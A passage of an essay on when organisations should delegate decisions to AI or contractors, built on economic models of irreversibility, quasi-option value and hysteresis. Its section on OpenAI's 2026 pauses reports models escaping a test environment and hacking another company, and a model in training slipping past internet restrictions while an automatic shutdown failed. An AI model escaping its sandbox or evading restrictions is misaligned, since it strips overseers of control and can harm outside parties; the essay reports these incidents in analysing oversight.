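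The study doesn't estimate how likely an irreversible delegation is. Its definition of a catastrophe covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation that nobody can price. Losing GPS would cost the United States an estimated $1 billion a day, so a hundred-day outage would reach the financial threshold, yet a country could recover from it. The five-year horizon is also short for a process that might take decades, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

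The experts also judged that AI users and the general public are the most vulnerable, while developers and governments bear most of the responsibility. So the people best placed to withdraw a delegation would often not be the ones it harms, much as with the banks and the borrowers they wrongly refused.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, a leading developer, paused several times in 2026, so competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping first. The table draws on OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and press reports.

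| When | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | Staff access to a model that works on its own for long periods | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
| July | Runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Restarted case by case |
| By mid-August | Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the latest models it meant to release | Restarted after two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
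| 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Restarted on 1 October |

The July and August measures followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The September pause began after a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot reported that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

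OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

OpenAI has described the cost only in general terms. In August, it wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power being monitored, an expense that continues after the pauses. In September, it gave up on the model that had escaped and planned a fresh training run. It also held back its next model and postponed its stock market listing until it could make what Altman called "confident safety decisions". Those two delays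 came from wider safety concerns, so they can't simply be attributed to the pause. Even so, the listing matters to a company that lost $39 billion in 2025 and needs to raise money.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most advanced work and survive. That refutes the strongest version of the competition argument, that any firm that pauses will fail. It doesn't refute the version that applies to the banks, because customers take time to leave and 11 days is not long. A two-year pause would be a much better test. Investors and rivals were watching for differences of even a few weeks. In August, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares.

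OpenAI also paused without taking back any decisions it had delegated to AI. During the September pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. It restarted with better security, partly thanks to the agents' work. During the August pause, work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the public did not have to manage without AI. The pauses therefore provide no evidence about how long hospitals, banks or ministries could do without it.

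It also helped that OpenAI had an obvious reason to act each time. A model had behaved badly, staff could see what it had done, and a few executives had the power to stop it. With gradual disempowerment, there would be no such obvious moment to act, and no single person or company could stop it.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was delegating more. It reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Staff were leading nearly all of the work seven months earlier, so the figure doesn't show that the company has lost the ability to do it. If those staff are fully occupied with the other 74%, each would have to lead about 35% more work to take everything back. Anthropic could probably manage that by doing less research for a while,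 but it would be far more willing to if its rivals did the same.

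## Whether to delegate before the risks are known

A principal that has not yet delegated can wait until it knows more about the risks, but it goes without the delegate's benefits in the meantime. Two papers from 1974 show that the usual way of weighing this choice makes acting at once look better than it is.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area. A planner who leaves the area alone can still build on it after learning that few people value it, but one who builds first can't restore it after learning that people loved it. Claude Henry reached much the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, list the assumptions behind the result: the future benefits are uncertain, the planner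 can't undo the choice, and more information may arrive before the next decision. Arrow, Fisher and Henry also assumed that the choice was all or nothing, or that benefits rose in proportion to the amount developed.

### A two-year example

Suppose a housing association's staff decide which repairs to do first, and the association is considering having software decide instead. Most of its homes are modern, but next year it will take over several hundred Victorian houses. Compared with leaving the decisions to staff, the software would gain the association £10,000 in the first year. In the second year, it would gain another £10,000 if it can cope with old houses, which has a probability of 0.6, and lose £30,000 if it can't. A neighbouring association is testing whether it can and will publish the answer at the end of the first year.

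If the association delegates now and can never take the decisions back, it can expect

10 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = 4.

That is better than 0, but the association should wait, because it can do better by deciding for itself in the first year and delegating in the second only if the news is good. It would then get nothing in the first year and 10 with probability 0.6 in the second, which is worth 6.

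The ordinary comparison wrongly valued refusing to delegate at 0. Without news, the association would never choose the software in the second year, because the software loses 6 on average that year. With news, it would choose the software in exactly the cases where the software works. The comparison therefore left out 6, the quasi-option value, which is the extra value of postponing an irreversible choice when the principal can use what it learns in the meantime. The association should delegate now only if the ordinary advantage of doing so, here 4, exceeds the quasi-option value.

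Sometimes it does. If the probability of failure were 0.3, delegating at once would be worth 8 and waiting only 7.

Economists also use "option value" in a second sense, which Traeger (2013) distinguishes from the first in *What's the Option?*. In the theory of investment associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, it means how much better off someone is when they can postpone a choice than when they must make it now or never. In this example it is 2, because the association gets 6 if it can postpone and 4 if it can't. An assessor who compared the ordinary advantage of 4 with this 2 would wrongly delegate at once.

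The second-year gain of 10 doesn't affect whether to wait, because the association would be using the software after good news under either plan. Delegating at once gains 10 in the first year. Waiting forgoes that gain but avoids a 0.4 chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 12. Of the possible outcomes, only the bad one affects the value of waiting, which Ben Bernanke called the "bad news principle" in a 1983 paper on investment. A principal deciding when to delegate should therefore focus on finding out how likely failure is and how large the loss would be, even though suppliers mostly offer information about success.

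### When reversal is possible at a price

Now suppose the association can take the decisions back after the first year at a reversal cost of *r*. It would pay this only after bad news, so delegating at once is worth

10 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4*r* = 16 − 0.4*r*,

as long as *r* is below 30. Above 30, going back costs more than putting up with the loss, so the association would keep the software and the value stays at 4.

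| Reversal cost | Value of delegating at once | Value of waiting | Better choice now | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 6 | Delegate | Take it back |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | Delegate | Take it back |
| 25 | 6 | 6 | Either | Take it back |
| 28 | 4.8 | 6 | Wait | Take it back |
| 40 | 4 | 6 | Wait | Keep the software |

Delegating at once is better than waiting only if the reversal cost *r* is below 25, but the threshold for reversing after bad news is 30. At a reversal cost of 28, the association would rightly take the decisions back after bad news, but it should have waited before delegating them. A manager who argues that "if it goes wrong we can reverse it, and we would" may be right about that and still be delegating too early.

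The gap also arises with other numbers. If the first-year gain is *g*, the probability of failure is *q* and the loss from failure is *L*, the principal should wait when the cost of reversal, *r*, exceeds *g*/*q*, and the cost threshold is *r* = *L*. The first point is lower than the second whenever *qL* is greater than *g*, which is also when waiting is better if the principal can't reverse at all. If *q* were below one third in the example, the association should delegate at once, however expensive reversal was. When news arrives continuously, economists find a similar gap between the point at which a principal should delegate and the point at which it should take the decision back.

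It is easy to underestimate *r*. If the association needs half a year to get its own staff deciding again, it will suffer half the loss of 30 in the meantime. That adds 15 to the reversal cost, so delegating at once is the better choice only if everything else costs less than 10. An estimate made before the launch, while the old team is still in place, will also usually be too low, because *r* is the cost at the end of the first year, when the news arrives. By then the staff may have left or lost practice, and the tenants' helpline may depend on the software's schedule.

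### What the principal can learn by waiting

This result depends on when the neighbour's report comes out. If it came out only after the association had to settle the second year's arrangements, waiting would be worth 0 and the association should delegate, which is worth 4. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, argues more generally that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, and that otherwise the size of the gain is an empirical question.

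The report also has to be good. Suppose it reaches the right conclusion with probability *a*, whether the software is sound or not, and the association follows it. Waiting is then worth

0.6*a* × 10 − 0.4(1 − *a*) × 30 = 18*a* − 12.

Waiting for a report that is right 80% of the time is worth only 2.4, which is less than 4. Waiting is better only if the report is right more than about 89% of the time. People who want to postpone a delegation "until we know more" should therefore be able to say what they expect to find out, by when and how reliably.

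Often nobody else is running a test, and the principal can learn about a delegate only by using it. Refusing to delegate anything then produces no information, but a small trial might. Suppose the association lets the software decide a share *s* of its repairs in the first year, can never take that share back, and learns the truth from the trial. It gains 10*s* in the first year and 6 on average from delegating everything after good news (counting the share already delegated), and it loses 12*s* on average from the share it is stuck with after bad news. The total is 6 − 2*s*, which is 5.8 for a trial of one tenth, 5 for a half and 4 for everything, so the best trial is the smallest one that reveals the truth.

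A trial can be too small to reveal the risks. If the software makes a disastrous mistake in one repair out of a thousand, a trial of 200 repairs has only an 18% chance of including one, and a trial would need about 3,000 repairs for a 95% chance. Some problems don't appear in a small trial however long it runs. A bank that tries lending software in one branch still has plenty of loan officers working elsewhere, so it won't find out what happens when there are none. It also can't learn from its own trial what happens when 20 banks all want their loan officers back. These problems appear only once delegation is widespread, when it is harder to reverse. David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980.

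### Delegating by degrees

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how the prospect of more information should affect a choice made today. For an all-or-nothing step that settles the future completely, if holding back is the better choice when little information is coming, it is also the better choice when more is coming. More information can't make the person deciding expect a worse result from holding back, because she can always ignore it, and it can't change what she expects from taking the step, because she could no longer act on it. This argument holds whatever her attitude to risk.

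Many delegations are a matter of degree, though. A ministry may be deciding how many of its offices to hand over, or how many of its own staff to keep. Epstein's result for these cases uses a function *J*(*x*, ξ), the best outcome the principal can expect if it first chose *x* and now holds beliefs ξ. These beliefs are a list of the probabilities of each possible state of the world. If *x* is the amount the principal keeps in its own hands, the slope of *J* with respect to *x* is the value of keeping a little more.

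- If that slope is a convex function of ξ, better information to come means that the principal should keep at least as much at first.
- If it is concave, the principal should keep no more than before, and perhaps less.
- If it is neither, the answer can go either way, depending on the information.

Convexity here means that keeping a little more control is worth at least as much, on average, to a principal who will get news as to one who won't. For the housing association, being free to decide for itself in the second year is worth 6 without news, because it avoids an average loss of 6. With news, that freedom is worth nothing if the software works and 30 if it doesn't, an average of 12. Delegating at once gains 10 in the first year, which is more than 6 but less than 12, so the association should delegate at once if no news is coming and wait if it is.

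Epstein's example is a planner who can turn farmland into motorways but not back again. An extra acre of farmland has some value later if she doesn't want it for a road, and none if she does. This makes the acre's value convex in her beliefs, so the more she expects to learn, the less she should pave at first. News that couldn't change her later decision has no effect on the first one.

In other cases, information is a reason to keep less capacity in-house. Suppose a council has delegated two services to contractors and knows that one of the two will fail next year, with each equally likely. Keeping its own emergency team costs 30 for each service. A failure costs 100 unless a team is already in place at that service.

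| Teams the council keeps | Expected cost without warning | Expected cost if it will know which contractor will fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 |

If the council expects no warning of which contractor will fail, it should keep two teams, because the second avoids an expected loss of 50. If it expects to find out in time, it should keep one team and dismiss the other today, even if it could never hire those people back. It could then send the remaining team where it is needed, so a second team would not reduce the expected loss.

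Something similar happens in Epstein's model of a person who divides her wealth between spending now and investing for later. If she will soon know more about investment returns, she has a reason to save more now, because spending is irreversible. But better information will also let her invest more profitably, so she can afford to spend more today. The outcome depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how much she dislikes risks to a given share of her wealth. The prospect of better information makes her save more if her relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

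Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that people enjoy now but that may turn out to be harmful. They found that the prospect of scientific progress is a reason to cut consumption early only if people's prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For the preferences in Epstein's model, with wealth *w*, prudence is (α + 1)/*w* and absolute risk aversion is α/*w*, so this condition also requires α to be below 1, though economists often assume a higher value.

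Narain and colleagues think Epstein's readers became too pessimistic about the original result. They show that some conditions other economists had called necessary are only sufficient, so the result can hold without them. They also argue that some apparent exceptions disappear if one measures how close the first choice is to the one that leaves most room for later decisions. In the published version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), they still find that the result fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another, which corresponds to a high α in Epstein's model.

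A principal deciding whether to make one irreversible delegation can therefore rely on the simple result. But to decide how many staff to keep in reserve, it has to work out whether the expected information would make the reserve more useful or partly replace it.

### When refusing is irreversible too

The association can still delegate next year if it waits, but principals sometimes lose the chance. If the supplier might fill its capacity with other customers, the value of waiting falls to 6 times the probability that the offer is still open. Waiting is then better only if that probability is above two thirds. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delay can also shrink the benefits gradually, and that waiting makes sense only if the principal expects to decide better later or expects the action itself to become more worthwhile.

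Refusing to delegate can also lead to deaths. Suppose an ambulance service is considering software that chooses which crew to send, and good evidence suggests it would save ten lives this year. The service may have sound reasons to wait, for example if the software could fail badly in a flood. But a manager who calls waiting "the safe option" has probably left out those ten deaths, which should count in the decision because adopting the software next year can't reverse them.

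Sometimes a principal has to commit money to keep making its own decisions. Suppose the housing association can keep its staff only by signing two-year contracts. If the news is good, it will delegate in the second year and still owe 5 to staff it no longer needs. Good news has a probability of 0.6, so the contracts lower the value of waiting by 3, from 6 to 3, and delegating at once is now better.

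Climate economists have argued about a conflict of this kind since the 1990s. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to emit less until people know how much damage the gases do. But power stations and other equipment for cutting emissions are expensive and hard to resell, which is a reason to build less of it until people know whether they need it. Kolstad (1996) analysed this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Pommeret and Prieur (2009) write in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* that the outcome in his model depends on factors such as how fast the gases decay and how fast the equipment wears out.

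When Kolstad put numbers into a related model, the second consideration mattered more. The model did not allow negative emissions, so the world could not quickly remove gases it had already emitted. This restriction made no difference in the simulations, because negative emissions were never the best choice, even after bad news. Likewise, a principal loses nothing by being unable to take back a delegated decision if it would never want to do so.

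Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't settle the matter. In their working paper, they also adapted an existing empirical model and found that, for most of the values they tried, countries should cut emissions less now if they expect to learn more about the damage than if they expect to learn nothing. This was awkward for economists who had cited Arrow, Fisher and Henry in support of faster action. But the finding only compares cuts with and without expected learning, so it doesn't imply that the right cut is small.

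Pommeret and Prieur reached a different conclusion from a model that includes both kinds of irreversibility. If a policy to cut emissions is cheap, the economy can pollute more at first because it can adopt the policy later. If the policy is expensive, the economy should pollute less from the start. With the values they considered realistic, a government that ignored both irreversibilities would allow too much pollution. These disagreements among careful modellers suggest that pointing out that one course is irreversible doesn't settle the question. A principal has to estimate what it would lose by being stuck with either course.

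### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far the association has known that the probability of failure is 0.4, but in practice it might have only a range of estimates. If it can't reverse the delegation, waiting is better whenever the probability of failure is above one third. So if experts' estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7, waiting is better whichever expert is right. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 0.7, the association needs some other way to choose.

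The table gives its total over the two years when delegation is irreversible and the neighbour's report is reliable.

| Choice | The software can cope with old houses | It can't |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate at once | 20 | −20 |
| Wait for the report | 10 | 0 |
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is at least as good as never delegating in both columns, so there is no reason to refuse permanently, whatever the probabilities. That leaves waiting and delegating at once. Under the maximin rule, the association would choose the option with the best worst case, which is waiting, because its worst outcome is 0 and that of delegating at once is −20. Under minimax regret, it would choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Delegating at once could fall short by 20 and waiting by 10, so this rule also favours waiting.

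Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. If the loss from failure in the second year were 15 instead of 30, the worst total from delegating at once would be −5. The association would still wait under maximin, but under minimax regret it would delegate, because its largest possible regret would be 5 if it delegated and 10 if it waited. Maximin is hard to defend as a general policy because it rules out accepting even a tiny possible loss for a huge likely gain.

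In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when the precautionary principle is defensible. Drawing on John Rawls, he limited it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The threats also have to be realistic, since people can imagine a disaster following from anything. The housing association doesn't meet these conditions because it could survive a loss of £20,000. A government deciding whether software should be able to launch nuclear weapons might meet them if it would gain only a few minutes.

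Many laws and treaties deal with unknown risks through the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would ban an activity until its proponents show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version forbids every course of action, including precaution. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until it is proven safe protects some people from side effects, but others may die for lack of it. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at one set of risks and forget the other. The objection is convincing against the strong version. It doesn't apply to the Rio version, which only rules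 out one bad excuse for inaction and so doesn't tell anyone how much precaution to take.

"Irreversible" also needs narrowing, and Sunstein (2008) separates two useful meanings in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. The first concerns lost flexibility, which people will give something up to keep because they expect to learn more, as the housing association does when it waits. The second concerns a loss that differs in kind from anything offered to make up for it, such as the extinction of a species. Someone who objects to letting a machine pass death sentences may mean the second. A calculation of quasi-option value wouldn't answer that objection, which need not depend on expecting new information.

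Sunstein has also proposed a narrower principle for harms that are both irreversible and catastrophic. Under this principle, people would pay extra to avoid such harms, and would sometimes guard against the worst outcome even though they can't estimate its probability. They would still have to count the precaution's costs and the risks it creates. Someone deciding whether to delegate would therefore consider the worst outcome of refusing as well as the worst outcome of delegating.

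### Caps when nobody knows where the tipping point is

A principal may also delegate a little more each year without knowing how much is too much. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a similar problem for activities such as burning fossil fuels. Each year's activity brings a benefit and adds to a stock. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe can happen at any time, at a rate of Δ. The tipping point is either zero, which means the stock has already passed it, or a known higher level, but nobody can observe which of the two it is.

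People do get indirect evidence, because each year without a catastrophe makes it less likely that they have passed the tipping point. If they start with a probability *q* that they have, then after *t* years without a catastrophe it falls to

*q*e^(−Δ*t*) / (1 − *q* + *q*e^(−Δ*t*)).

With *q* = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1 a year, ten quiet years bring it down to 27%.

Let ζ be the level of activity that someone would choose who ignored the future. At a stock of *X*, the best policy sets activity at

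ζ + *W*′(*X*) + [*q*′(*X*)/(1 − *q*(*X*))] × [*W*(*X*) − φ(*X*)].

Here *W* is the expected future benefit, φ is what that benefit would be if we had already passed the tipping point, *q*(*X*) is the updated probability that we have, and a prime means the rate of change as the stock grows. Both terms after ζ are negative, so they are reasons for restraint. The first arises because a larger stock brings the higher tipping point closer. The second arises because people who go slowly live through more quiet years before the stock reaches any given level, so they know more when it does.

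Guillouet and Martimort then suppose that society delegates the choice to a succession of office-holders. Each takes office assigning the same fixed probability *p* to the tipping point having already passed, and ignores the evidence from her predecessors' quiet years. The last term disappears from her calculation, and she does too much too early. A high *p* makes this worse, because someone who thinks the tipping point has probably passed sees little point in holding back.

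A constitution can't list the right level of activity for every possible stock, but it can cap what the first office-holders do. Guillouet and Martimort prove that such a cap makes society better off if *p* is higher than *q* and the higher tipping point is either very near or very far away. They regard this as a justification for the precautionary principle as a second-best rule when society can't rely on the people in charge to learn. They expect this rule to matter less for independent agencies with long memories than for governments with high turnover.

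The proof covers only a momentary cap at the very start, and it doesn't settle what happens when the tipping point is at an intermediate distance. If office-holders are too optimistic, with *p* below *q*, the same formula can justify a minimum level of activity instead of a cap. Using the result to limit how quickly ministries delegate therefore requires knowing whether ministers tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the paper has no data on that.

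Quiet years are also weaker evidence for a principal than for Guillouet and Martimort's society. They are reassuring only to the extent that passing the tipping point would soon have caused trouble, and crossing the capability threshold often causes none for a long time. If Δ is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten quiet years lower the probability that the threshold has been crossed only from 50% to about 48%.

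## When it pays to delegate and when it pays to take back

The housing association's uncertainty ended when its neighbour published the report, but most principals never get a final answer. The benefit of a delegation keeps rising and falling, and a principal may delegate, take the decision back and later delegate again. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm that enters a market when prices are high and leaves when they are low, and the same equations work for handing over a decision and taking it back. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out the wider theory.

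Suppose a hospital group can pay a contractor £1 million a year to schedule its operations. The yearly benefit, *b*, is what the group gains before paying that fee, such as the wages it saves on its own schedulers and the income from extra operations. Amounts below are in £ million. The benefit changes randomly by around 10% a year (its volatility, σ) but does not rise or fall on average. Delegating has a one-off cost, *k*, of 4, and taking the decision back has a reversal cost, *r*. The group discounts future amounts at 2.5% a year (ρ), so 1 a year for ever is worth 1/0.025 = 40 today.

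If the benefit were certain never to change, the group should delegate when *b* is above 1.10, which is the fee plus a year's interest on the 4 it has to spend. If withdrawal were free, it should take the decision back when *b* is below 1.00. When the benefit does change, the two thresholds are much further apart. The group should delegate when *b* rises to the upper threshold, *H*, take the decision back when *b* falls to the lower one, *L*, and leave things as they are in between. This produces hysteresis. At a benefit of 1.2, the group may or may not be delegating, depending on which threshold the benefit reached last.

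### Finding the two thresholds

Let *V*₀(*b*) be the value of the group's position while it does its own scheduling, and *V*₁(*b*) the value while the contractor does it. Both include everything the group can expect to gain in future by delegating and taking back at the right times. As long as the group leaves things alone, its position has to earn a return of 2.5% a year, and this requires

*V*₀(*b*) = *B* *b*^β

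*V*₁(*b*) = 40*b* − 40 + *A* *b*^(−α).

Here β and −α are the solutions, 2.79 and −1.79, of ½σ²ξ(ξ − 1) = ρ. The value of delegating for ever would be 40*b* − 40. The term with *A* is the extra value of being able to take the decision back, which is larger when the benefit is low. The term with *B* is the value of being able to delegate later, which is larger when the benefit is high.

Two conditions hold at each threshold. Value matching means that the group is indifferent between acting and waiting there, once it has counted the cost of acting. Smooth pasting means that the two values also change at the same rate as *b* changes. If they didn't, the group could do better by acting slightly earlier or slightly later. In symbols, value matching is

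*V*₁(*H*) − *V*₀(*H*) = *k* and *V*₁(*L*) − *V*₀(*L*) = −*r*,

and smooth pasting is

*V*₁′(*H*) = *V*₀′(*H*) and *V*₁′(*L*) = *V*₀′(*L*).

That makes four equations for *A*, *B*, *H* and *L*, which a computer can solve. With free withdrawal, the thresholds are about 1.47 and 0.77 (*A* is 7.68 and *B* is 6.36). With a reversal cost of 4, they are about 1.56 and 0.65 (*A* is 5.46 and *B* is 6.03). Substituting the values back into the equations confirms both solutions.

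| Threshold | *V*₁ | *V*₀ | *V*₁ − *V*₀ | Slope of *V*₁ | Slope of *V*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free withdrawal, *H* = 1.467 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 4.0 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Free withdrawal, *L* = 0.766 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Reversal cost 4, *H* = 1.556 | 24.7 | 20.7 | 4.0 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Reversal cost 4, *L* = 0.653 | −2.2 | 1.8 | −4.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

With a reversal cost of 4, a benefit of 1.2 is still below the upper threshold, even though delegating for ever would be worth 8 and cost only 4. Delegating at once is worth 7.9 after the set-up cost, while waiting is worth 10.0. A group that waits can avoid paying 4 to delegate just before the benefit falls. This is the same quasi-option value as in the two-year example, except that here news never stops arriving.

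Even small costs keep the thresholds well apart. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) uses approximate formulas to explain why. For the hospital group, a rough calculation puts each threshold about (3σ²(*k* + *r*)/4)^(1/3) away from the fee of 1 when the costs are small. If delegating cost 0.04 and withdrawal were free, the thresholds would be about 1.07 and 0.93. The gap would still be about a fifth as wide as before, even though the cost is a hundredth of what it was. A principal who could take the decision back tomorrow for almost nothing may therefore still be right to put up with a small loss.

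### When taking back never pays

As the reversal cost rises, the lower threshold falls, and eventually it disappears.

| Reversal cost | Delegate above | Take back below | Take back below, if the benefit never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 40 or more | 1.71 | Never | Never |

The last row follows from a simple argument. The most the group can save by taking the decision back is the contractor's fee, every year for ever. That is worth 1/0.025 = 40, and it would save that much only if the contractor had become completely useless. So if the reversal cost is above 40, the group should never pay it, however low the benefit falls. If the reversal cost is below 40, a low enough benefit makes going back worthwhile, because keeping a useless contractor for ever costs 40. With *c* for the running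 cost, the principal never takes the decision back once

*r* > *c*/ρ.

This is the exact form of the cost threshold. The group is beyond it when the benefit *b* is above *L*, and a fall in the benefit can bring the group back. Once *r* is above *c*/ρ, the group can't be brought back by any fall in the benefit.

This condition depends heavily on the discount rate, but not on volatility or the cost of delegating. At 10% a year, the limit is 10 instead of 40, so an impatient principal gets stuck much sooner. A minister who expects to leave office in three years, and ignores everything after that, would pay at most 3 to get rid of a contractor who did nothing.

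### Staying on at a loss without making a mistake

An arrangement can be worth keeping even if it would not be worth starting today. Managers sometimes review an arrangement by asking whether they would start it now, which can lead them to end it too early. With a reversal cost of 4, the hospital group should not start the arrangement if the benefit is below 1.56, but should end an existing one only if the benefit falls below 0.65. At a benefit of 0.9, the group loses 0.1 a year but should continue, because leaving costs 4 and the benefit may recover.

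This can last a long time. If the benefit is 0.9 today, there is about a 64% chance that it won't fall to 0.65 in the next ten years, so the group would probably still be delegating after a decade and would have been right to do so throughout. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) notes that real firms often stay in business for long periods while making operating losses, which the standard theory of investment can't easily explain.

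Two hospital groups with the same benefit and the same costs can also make opposite choices. Suppose both have a benefit of 1.2 today, but one group's benefit peaked at 1.6 three years ago and the other's never went above 1.5. Only the first group delegated. Both followed the best policy, though a consultant who compared them might conclude that one was badly run.

An assessor therefore can't infer bias, including the sunk-cost bias that Staw studied, from a delegation's losses alone. But a manager who doesn't want to take the decision back can also use the model as an excuse. Anyone who uses it to defend a losing delegation should be able to say how low the benefit would have to fall before they ended the delegation. If they can't give a number, or they lower it each time the benefit gets close, the model doesn't support their case.

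### A reversal cost that grows

The model assumes that the reversal cost *r* stays the same, but it usually grows as staff leave or lose practice and other people come to depend on the delegate. If a group's reversal cost would be 4 next month but more than 40 in five years, the group shouldn't delegate at 1.56, the threshold for a constant cost of 4. The right threshold is somewhere between 1.56 and 1.71.

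Once the group has delegated, the advice to be patient can be wrong if the cost of going back is rising. Suppose going back costs 4 today, but the last people who could train new schedulers retire tonight, and from tomorrow it will cost more than 40. The group must choose today whether to go back or stay for good. If the benefit is *b*, staying is worth 40*b* − 40. Going back costs 4 but leaves the group free to delegate again, permanently, if the benefit reaches 1.71. That freedom is worth about 5.46*b*^2.79. The two choices are equally good when *b* is about 1.06.

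So the group should take the decision back tonight if the benefit is below 1.06. If the reversal cost were going to stay at 4, it should wait until the benefit fell to 0.65. At a benefit of 1.05, it should take the decision back even though the contractor is earning slightly more than the fee. The example is extreme, since costs rarely jump overnight, but a principal that looks only at this year's profit and loss would have no reason to consider taking the decision back.

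A group that doesn't see the increase coming makes the opposite mistake. If the reversal cost *r* rises unnoticed from 4 to 20, the lower threshold falls from 0.65 to 0.33. If the benefit later drops to 0.5, the group will be right to keep delegating, although it would have taken the work back if it had kept *r* at 4. The group can make a sensible decision each year, given that year's costs, and still end up with a contractor whose work is worth half his fee.

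### What else the model leaves out

In the model, the benefit can fall towards zero but never below it. Real delegates, however, can do harm. If this contractor's mistakes cost the group 1 a year on top of his fee, getting rid of him would save 2 a year for ever. That saving is worth 80, so a reversal cost of 40 would no longer rule out removing him. The "never" in the table therefore applies only to delegates whose failures do no damage, and not to cases like the restaurant owner's buyer who began to steal.

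The principal also has to guess the volatility, which affects the thresholds. With a reversal cost of 4, they are about 1.34 and 0.74 if volatility is 5%, and 2.00 and 0.54 if it is 20%. A principal with ten years of annual figures could estimate the volatility only to within about a fifth, and one considering a new kind of delegate has no such figures. It can at least calculate the thresholds for a low and a high guess. If the benefit is 0.5 and the reversal cost is 4, both guesses lead to the same decision, so the principal doesn't need to know which is right.

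The current benefit may be even harder to measure. The group needs to know how well it would schedule operations itself, and it knows less about that the longer the contractor does the work.

Other economists have changed the model's assumptions and found that the gap can take a different form. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied research projects with unpredictable results and found that a firm should sometimes abandon a project while its expected profit is still positive. A principal paying to develop an untested delegate may be closer to her case than to Dixit's. Guerra, Kort and colleagues, in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, let a firm suspend operations as well as leave for good. In their model, a firm near the point of leaving may leave if the price falls but suspend operations if it rises, a result that a model with only two states would not suggest.

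### Whether firms and people follow such thresholds

Benaroch, Dai and Kauffman applied these ideas to outsourcing in *Should We Go Our Own Way?* They calculated the level of demand at which a client should take its computing services back from a vendor, and found that this level depends on the vendor's fees and how volatile demand is. The best evidence of what people actually do comes from studies of closing mines and giving up projects. These studies are an imperfect guide to delegation, because a company usually still knows how to run a mine after shutting it for a year.

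Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Owners can close a mine when the gold price is low and reopen it later, but closing and reopening both cost money. Between 1988 and 1993 the price fell from about $470 an ounce to $330, and the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. An otherwise average mine had a 91.5% chance of being open if it had been open the year before, and a 16.0% chance if it had been closed.

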